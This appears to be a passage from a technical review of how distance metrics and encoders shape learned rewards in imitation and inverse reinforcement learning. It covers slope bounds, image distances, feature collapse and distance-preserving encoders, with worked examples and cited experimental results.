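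According to the paper, a discriminator that treats every pair separately gives zero weight to any good action that appears only in the mixed data, so the method does no better than copying the expert data alone. A smoother discriminator can extend high scores from expert pairs to similar pairs in the mixed data. This benefit has little to do with pessimism, because it comes from raising the scores of pairs that the expert data do not contain.

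*RORL* (2022) comes closest to the missing test, although it learns values instead of rewards. It trains values to change little between nearby states and adds a separate loss that lowers them at unfamiliar states and actions. Both parts affected performance in tests on a simulated walking robot. Keeping the smoothing but setting the range of unfamiliar states to zero sharply reduced performance. The paper's explanation is that smoothing alone may overestimate values at those states.

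## How the distance metric decides what is nearby

Slope bounds, distance penalties and negative samples all require the designer to choose a distance between states. The difference in speed was an obvious choice for the cart, but there is no obvious choice for a robot with a camera, and which unseen states count as close to the demonstrations can change from one reasonable distance to another. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about imitation methods that match an agent's states to an expert's, where the chosen distance determines which behavior counts as similar.

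### Units and norms

The value of L depends on the units. The cart's straight-line reward rises by 0.5 per m/s, which is about 0.14 per km/h. Changing the units is harmless if the designer also converts L, but many designers keep the usual target slope of 1 whatever the units. At 10 m/s, a limit of 1 per m/s allows rewards from −4 to 8, whereas a limit of 1 per km/h allows −19.6 to 23.6 at the same speed.

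With two or more coordinates, changing L may not be enough to undo a change of units. Suppose the state also includes the cart's tilt, and the demonstration shows an upright cart moving at 4 m/s. One unseen state differs from it only in being 1 m/s faster, and another only in having a tilt of 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. If tilt is recorded in radians, the tilted cart is nearer to the demonstration (0.5 against 1). If it is recorded in degrees, the faster cart is nearer (1 against 29). A distance penalty would therefore rank the two states in opposite orders depending on the units.

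A common remedy is to put all coordinates on a similar scale. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) normalizes states before finding their nearest neighbors, and first clips extreme values or takes logarithms where outliers would distort the scale. The designer still has to choose the scale, though. Suppose the designer divides each coordinate by its spread in the demonstrations. If a careful driver's tilt varied by only 0.01 radians, a tilt of 0.5 radians is 50 units away, which seems right. But a temperature reading that barely changed during the recordings would get the same heavy weight, although a warmer day is harmless.

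The norm, which combines the coordinate differences into one distance, matters too. Adler and Lunz (2018), in *Banach Wasserstein GAN*, show that the usual gradient penalty assumes Euclidean distance because it uses the Euclidean length of the gradient. Any other norm needs its own measure of slope, called the dual norm. For example, suppose a reward has slopes of 0.6 and 0.8 along two coordinates:

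| Distance between states | Matching measure of slope | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Euclidean length of the gradient | 1 |
| Largest single difference | Sum of the absolute slopes | 1.4 |
| Sum of the differences | Largest absolute slope | 0.8 |

The same reward meets a bound of 1 under two of these distances and breaks it under the other. The distances can differ much more for images. An 84 by 84 pixel image has 7,056 coordinates, so a reward with a Euclidean slope of at most 1 can change by as much as 84 when every pixel changes by 1.

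Adler and Lunz also point out that the usual penalty weight, λ, suits only the Euclidean norm. Their rule of thumb is to set λ to the average norm of the training data, which is about 27 for a standard set of small photographs, instead of the usual 10. When they trained image generators with other norms, the best one scored 8.31 on a common measure of image quality, compared with 7.86 for the ordinary gradient penalty. Part of that gain may come from the new settings rather than the norm.

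### Walls and paths

Two states can be close in straight-line distance even when an agent must travel far to get from one to the other. For example, a small robot has to reach a charger beside a wall 0.2 m thick, and the demonstrations end there with a reward of 10. Behind the wall is a storeroom that no demonstration enters, and the route to it through the door is 20 m long. With L = 1 per meter of straight-line distance, the reward just behind the wall must be between 9.8 and 10.2, so a dead end scores nearly as high as the charger. A penalty of 1.1 per meter of straight-line distance lowers that score by only 0.22.

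The distance measured along the path is 20 m. The bound then allows any reward from −10 to 30, and the penalty subtracts 22. A longer distance therefore loosens a slope bound but strengthens a distance penalty. The looser bound allows a correctly low reward in the storeroom, but also a very high one.

A penalty steeper than L keeps the rewards of unseen states below those of their nearest demonstrated states only if the bound and the penalty use the same distance. If the bound used path distance and the penalty used straight-line distance, the storeroom could still score 30 − 0.22 = 29.78.

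Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, argue that many earlier imitation methods with a Wasserstein critic overlooked this problem. Their own method, LWAIL, starts by training a network on random movements. The network estimates how often an agent in state s will visit a later state s₊ while it heads for a goal z, and it has the form

V(s, s₊, z) = φ(s)ᵀ T(z) ψ(s₊)

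Here φ(s) and ψ(s₊) are vectors and T(z) is a matrix. LWAIL keeps φ, freezes it, and trains an ordinary gradient-penalized critic on φ(s) instead of s. The critic's slope is then measured relative to the distance between embeddings, which partly reflects which states the agent can reach from which others.

Yang and colleagues tested this in two mazes, and added random noise to the starting state so that the agent began in situations missing from the demonstrations. The scores are normalized returns:

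| Maze | Noise in the starting state | With the embedding | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0 | 144.6 | 117.9 |
| Medium | 0.2 | 143.4 | −17.0 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 135.1 | −17.0 |
| Large | 0 | 156.7 | 148.3 |
| Large | 0.2 | 157.0 | −11.1 |
| Large | 0.5 | 157.1 | −11.1 |

From familiar starting states, the agent handled the walls fairly well even without the embedding. From unfamiliar ones it failed completely, so the choice of distance mattered most outside the data. These agents learned online with a critic that kept receiving new samples, so a frozen reward might behave differently.

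On four simulated walking and running robots, the embedding raised the average score from 74.4 to 99.1. Two robots accounted for nearly all of the gain. But when Yang and colleagues gave the same embedding to WDAIL, an earlier Wasserstein method, its average score fell from 89.9 to 53.0.

Some offline evidence also comes from *Offline Imitation from Observation via Primal Wasserstein State Occupancy Matching* (2023), where imitation with Euclidean distance failed. The best results came from combining a discriminator with a distance from contrastive learning, which here gave similar vectors to states that follow one another and different vectors to unrelated states.

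Euclidean embeddings cannot reproduce every path distance exactly. Suppose three corridors, each 1 m long, meet at a hub, so the far ends of any two corridors are 2 m apart by path. In Euclidean space, the hub would have to be the midpoint of each pair of far ends, which is impossible for all three pairs at once. Euclidean distance is also the same in both directions, while path distance can depend on direction. For example, a cart may be able to tip over in one step but be unable to right itself.

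### Distances between images

Euclidean distance compares two images pixel by pixel. Suppose a robot must push a block to a marked spot. Its camera shows the block as a 3-by-3 white square in a black 84-by-84 image, where black is 0 and white is 1. If the block moves to a position that doesn't overlap its old one, nine pixels turn black and nine turn white, so the distance is √18 ≈ 4.2 whether the block moved 3 pixels or 30. If the background brightens by 0.1 instead, 7,047 pixels change by 0.1 each, and the distance is √70.47 ≈ 8.4.

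| Image | Distance from the demonstrated success |
|---|---|
| Block 1 pixel off target | 2.4 |
| Block 3 pixels off target | 4.2 |
| Block 30 pixels off target | 4.2 |
| Block knocked out of view | 3.0 |
| Block on target, background brighter by 0.05 | 4.2 |
| Block on target, background brighter by 0.1 | 8.4 |

Under the distance metric, a harmless change in lighting is twice as far from the demonstration as a failed task, and knocking the block off the table is closer to success than leaving it 3 pixels from the target.

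The brighter light also makes success and failure harder to tell apart. In the original light, a distance penalty with λ = 1 separates them by 4.2. In the brighter room, success is 8.4 from the demonstration and failure is 9.3, so the penalty separates them by only 0.9.

Random noise makes poor negative samples for images. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every pixel moves the image by about 0.1 × 84 = 8.4, but the result is a grainy picture of the same scene. The noise practically never produces a picture with the block in another place. Training on these samples would therefore lower the reward for grainy images but do little to lower it for failures. Luo, Xu and Ma, who used such noise on low-dimensional states in VINS, warn that it "may not make sense for high-dimensional pixel observation". They suggest adding the noise in a learned representation instead, but a noisy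 vector there may not correspond to any real image.

If the designer knows which pixels matter, giving them more weight can help. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* does this for MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games that put different kinds of objects in separate image layers. Its metric counts the pixels that differ and gives more weight to layers with few marked pixels, so a single-pixel ball still matters alongside rows of bricks.

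Raw pixels can be adequate when the scene never changes. *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Visual Observations using Latent Information* (Giammarino, Queeney and Paschalidis, 2023) compared LAIfO, which imitates videos through learned vectors, with PatchAIL, which works directly on pixels. The expert and the agent acted in identical scenes. LAIfO had the higher final score on nine of 13 simulated tasks, but often by a small margin, such as 960 against 955 for walking, and its advantage in speed was clearer.

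Giammarino, Queeney and Paschalidis (2024), in *Visually Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning from Videos with Contrastive Learning*, trained an encoder to give similar vectors to two randomly brightened or darkened versions of the same images, and different vectors to different images. When the lighting changed between the expert's videos and the agent's scene, their agent earned a return of 895, compared with 65 for LAIfO and 18 for PatchAIL, although both received the same altered images in training.

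The encoder learned to ignore brightness because the researchers chose to alter it. The same method performed poorly with no alterations or with a broad mix of brightness, color and geometric changes. The encoder would not have learned from the expert's videos alone that lighting was irrelevant, just as the cart's recordings do not show that tilt is relevant.

### A reward on top of an encoder

Rewards for images usually have two parts:

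r(x) = g(φ(x))

The encoder φ turns the image x into a vector, and a smaller network g, the reward head, turns the vector into a number. In LAIfO, the gradient penalty applies to the discriminator's slope with respect to the vectors, at points on straight lines between expert and agent vectors. If this succeeds in keeping the slope of g below L, then

|r(x) − r(y)| ≤ L · ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖

The bound applies only to distance as measured by the encoder. To get a bound in pixel distance, the designer must also limit the slope of φ. If that slope is at most K, the reward's slope in pixel distance is at most L · K. Without such a limit, two nearly identical images may have distant vectors and very different rewards.

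Training can also remove a penalty on g alone by rescaling the vectors. Suppose g has a slope of 2, so that a penalty with a target of 1 and λ = 10 equals 10. Multiplying every vector by 10 and dividing the slope of g by 10 leaves every reward the same, but the slope is now 0.2 and a one-sided penalty is zero. Multiplying the vectors by 2 instead brings the slope to exactly 1, which makes a two-sided penalty zero as well.

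This can happen whenever the reward loss trains the encoder and the head together. Freezing the encoder, as LWAIL does, prevents it. LAIfO blocks the discriminator's training signal from reaching the encoder, but Giammarino and colleagues say they do this to keep the vectors from favoring any one of the networks that share them. The loss for the value estimates still trains LAIfO's encoder, so the distances used to measure the slope can change during training.

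Normalizing the vectors is another fix. In SR-Reward, where the reward decays with feature distance, Azad and colleagues use nonnegative features that sum to 1, so training cannot inflate them. The features of two states can therefore be at most √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. This cap is harmless in their robot-hand tasks, where σ = 0.3 and the reward would be almost zero at that distance. In their walking and running tasks, σ = 3 and the decay factor at that distance is exp(−1.41/9) ≈ 0.85, so a change of state alone can lower the target reward by at most 15%. Any further reduction has to come from the difference in actions, which the distance also includes.

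### When different states get the same vector

*Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) defines feature collapse as a network mapping distinct inputs to identical features. If φ(x) = φ(y), then r(x) = r(y) for every head g. An unseen state that collapses onto a demonstrated one therefore gets the same reward, and a penalty on the distance between their feature vectors is zero.

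Suppose the cart's encoder keeps the wheel speed and drops the tilt, which never changed in the demonstrations. A cart lying on its side with its wheels spinning at 4 m/s then has the same vector as an upright cart driving at 4 m/s, so both get a reward of 2, and changing L or λ cannot give them different rewards.

Collapse can also turn a negative sample into a positive one. If SR-Reward's encoder gives a noisy state the same features as the original and the action is unchanged, the feature distance is 0, so the loss trains the network to give the noisy state the full reward. The encoder is also trained to predict the next state's features from the current features and the action, but that task alone doesn't prevent collapse, because an encoder with constant output would solve it perfectly.

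A continuous encoder that compresses its input must map some different images to the same vector. For example, no continuous function can give every possible image of 7,056 pixels its own vector of 50 numbers, by a theorem of topology. Even an encoder that gives each training image a different vector can map other images to those same vectors.

The encoder is also a trained network, and it extrapolates outside its training data as the reward head does. Kang, Setlur and colleagues found that the features of unfamiliar images often shrink as they pass through a network, which may bring very different unfamiliar images close together. Training the encoder on broader data than the demonstrations, such as LWAIL's random movements, reduces this problem only for the states that data covers.

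In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a fixed visual reward that barely distinguished this from opening the upper drawer. The reward came from Robometer, a published model that scores camera frames against a written instruction. Among the untrained policy's attempts, a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. It scored higher than a randomly chosen failure in which the robot opened the upper drawer only 54% of the time, where chance is 50%.

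Most failures made little progress and scored low, so the overall accuracy looked good. Training on the reward then increased both successes and wrong-drawer failures. The table gives the changes in percentage points:

| Reward used in training | Successes | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer on edited frames | +14.1 | +1.9 |

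On a physical robot, the wrong-drawer rate was 8.3% before training, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on true completion. The experiments measured scores rather than internal features, so they don't show whether the encoder merged the two drawers or a later layer discarded the difference between them.

The researchers edited each frame by redrawing the scene, returning every object that the instruction did not name to its starting position. In the edited frames, a robot that had opened the wrong drawer seemed to have moved nothing. This fix changes which scenes look alike to the reward model without changing the model. It requires knowing which objects should count and having a way to redraw the scene.

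### Perceptual, behavioral and temporal distances

Perceptual distances compare the responses of a pretrained image network instead of raw pixels. LPIPS, a widely used example, weights those responses to match people's judgments of image similarity. *Aligning One-Step Generative Models with Reward-Weighted Transport Distillation* (2026) measures distance between the features of a frozen image encoder, because pixel distance poorly reflects similarity in appearance and meaning. Such distances should help with small lighting changes. But a person can barely distinguish a block on its target from one 3 pixels away, and a robot may fail the task by that margin.

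Bisimulation ignores appearance. Two states are close if they give similar rewards and lead to states that are again close. When nothing is random, a common form is

d(x, y) = |r(x) − r(y)| + γ · d(x′, y′)

where x′ and y′ are the next states. A change in lighting has no effect on this distance if it affects neither the rewards nor the movement. The difficulty for inverse reinforcement learning is that the formula needs the reward, which is what the learner is trying to find. Suppose the cart holds either 4 or 10 m/s, and γ = 0.99. If the reward at 10 m/s is the learned value of 5, the difference is 3 at every step and the distance is 3/(1 − 0.99) = 300. If it is the true value of −1, the difference is again 3 and the distance is again 300. And if the learner had wrongly given 10 m/s a reward of 2, the distance would be 0.

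DeepMDP applies a related principle by training an encoder whose vectors predict the reward and the next vector. It depends on the reward in the same way. *PAMD* (2026) treats bisimulation learning as fitting a behavioral distance into a vector space, and stresses that how well an encoder generalizes depends on how well that distance fits. In the three-corridor example, the fit cannot be exact.

Temporal distance is the number of steps needed to get from one state to another. It includes the detour around a wall, and an encoder can learn it from recordings without using the reward. In *VLD* (2025), a network for robot navigation predicts the temporal distance from recent camera images to a goal image. However, a safe state can be only one step from a disastrous one. If the cart gains 1 m/s per step, an upright cart at 5 m/s and a tipped one at 6 m/s are neighbors.

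Some methods skip the separate reward network and compute the reward from the distance. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) describes VIP, which learns a representation in which distance to a goal image can serve as the reward. *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (2026) bases the reward on the average log-distance to the nearest expert vectors, with closer states getting more reward. These rewards fall with distance by definition, whereas a slope bound only limits how fast a reward can change. But an unseen state whose vector matches an expert's still gets the highest possible reward. A logarithmic reward also flattens as distance grows. With −log(1 + d), moving from a distance of 0 to 1 lowers the reward by 0.69, and moving from 10 to 11 lowers it by only 0.09.

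The best formula for turning distance into reward depends on the metric. *FOCUS* (2026) compared several such formulas for simulated bodies that imitate recorded movements. With Euclidean-type distance, an exponential formula beat a logarithmic one on three of four tasks, and the plain negative distance gave returns near zero on three tasks. With cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two vectors, the logarithmic formula performed best on every task. Rescaling the vectors does not change their cosine distance, so the metric cannot distinguish two vectors that differ only in length.

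These distances all compare single states, but some tasks depend on the order of events. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an agent that visits the right places in reverse order earns the same reward as one that visits them in the correct order, because the method matches individual video frames. Their alternative multiplies the probabilities that the agent has covered each frame in sequence. On simulated manipulation tasks where the expert's timing differed from the agent's, it raised the average score from 0.11 to 0.50, where 1 is the expert's level.

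### Encoders that preserve distance

A designer can rule out collapse by limiting the encoder from below as well as from above:

L₁ · d(x, y) ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x, y)

This is a bi-Lipschitz condition. Because L₁ is positive, the encoder can't map two different inputs to the same vector. An ordinary Lipschitz bound gives only the right-hand inequality, which even a constant encoder satisfies.

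*Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025) lists several ways to enforce both sides, including two-sided gradient penalties, reversible networks, and spectral normalization in networks with residual connections. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, giving x + h(x). If the slope of h is at most c, and c is less than 1, the layer multiplies every distance by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With c = 0.5, ten such layers could shrink a distance to a thousandth of its original size or stretch it 58-fold.

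A two-sided gradient penalty is not fully reliable for this purpose because it controls the slope only in the steepest direction and may leave the others flat. For example, a function that outputs the cart's speed and ignores its tilt has a steepest slope of exactly 1 everywhere, so it incurs no penalty.

The best-known method of this kind is the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). It combines spectral normalization in the encoder with a final layer that approximates a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), SNGP detects unfamiliar inputs about as well as an ensemble of networks, with close to the compute needed to run one network.

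*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) compared a version of SNGP with deep kernel learning, which also puts a Gaussian process on learned features but does not apply spectral normalization. SNGP's uncertainty estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the risk they were meant to track, compared with 0.38 for deep kernel learning. The two methods also have different final layers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of preserving distances. These tests did not involve a policy search.

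An encoder that preserves distances also preserves the faults of the original metric. In the SNGP condition, as stated in *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (2025), d is whatever distance the designer chooses for the inputs. If d is pixel distance, the encoder has to place a brighter image of the same room farther from the original than an image with a misplaced block, unless L₂ is at least about twice L₁. An encoder that ignored lighting would violate the lower limit.

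*ConflictGuide* (2026) describes a related problem in SNGP, where compressing features to separate classes conflicts with preserving the geometry that the uncertainty estimate depends on. The paper checks for distortion by comparing feature distances with input distances for many pairs, after removing any scaling common to all pairs. Multiplying every vector by 10 would therefore not affect the check.

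Even with a good metric, a Gaussian process does not make the reward low in unfamiliar states. Far from the data, its average prediction returns to a default, often zero, and its uncertainty rises to a maximum. Zero is the reward the cart gets for standing still, and it is higher than the true reward for tipping over. To make the reward pessimistic, the designer still has to subtract a multiple of the uncertainty from the average prediction.
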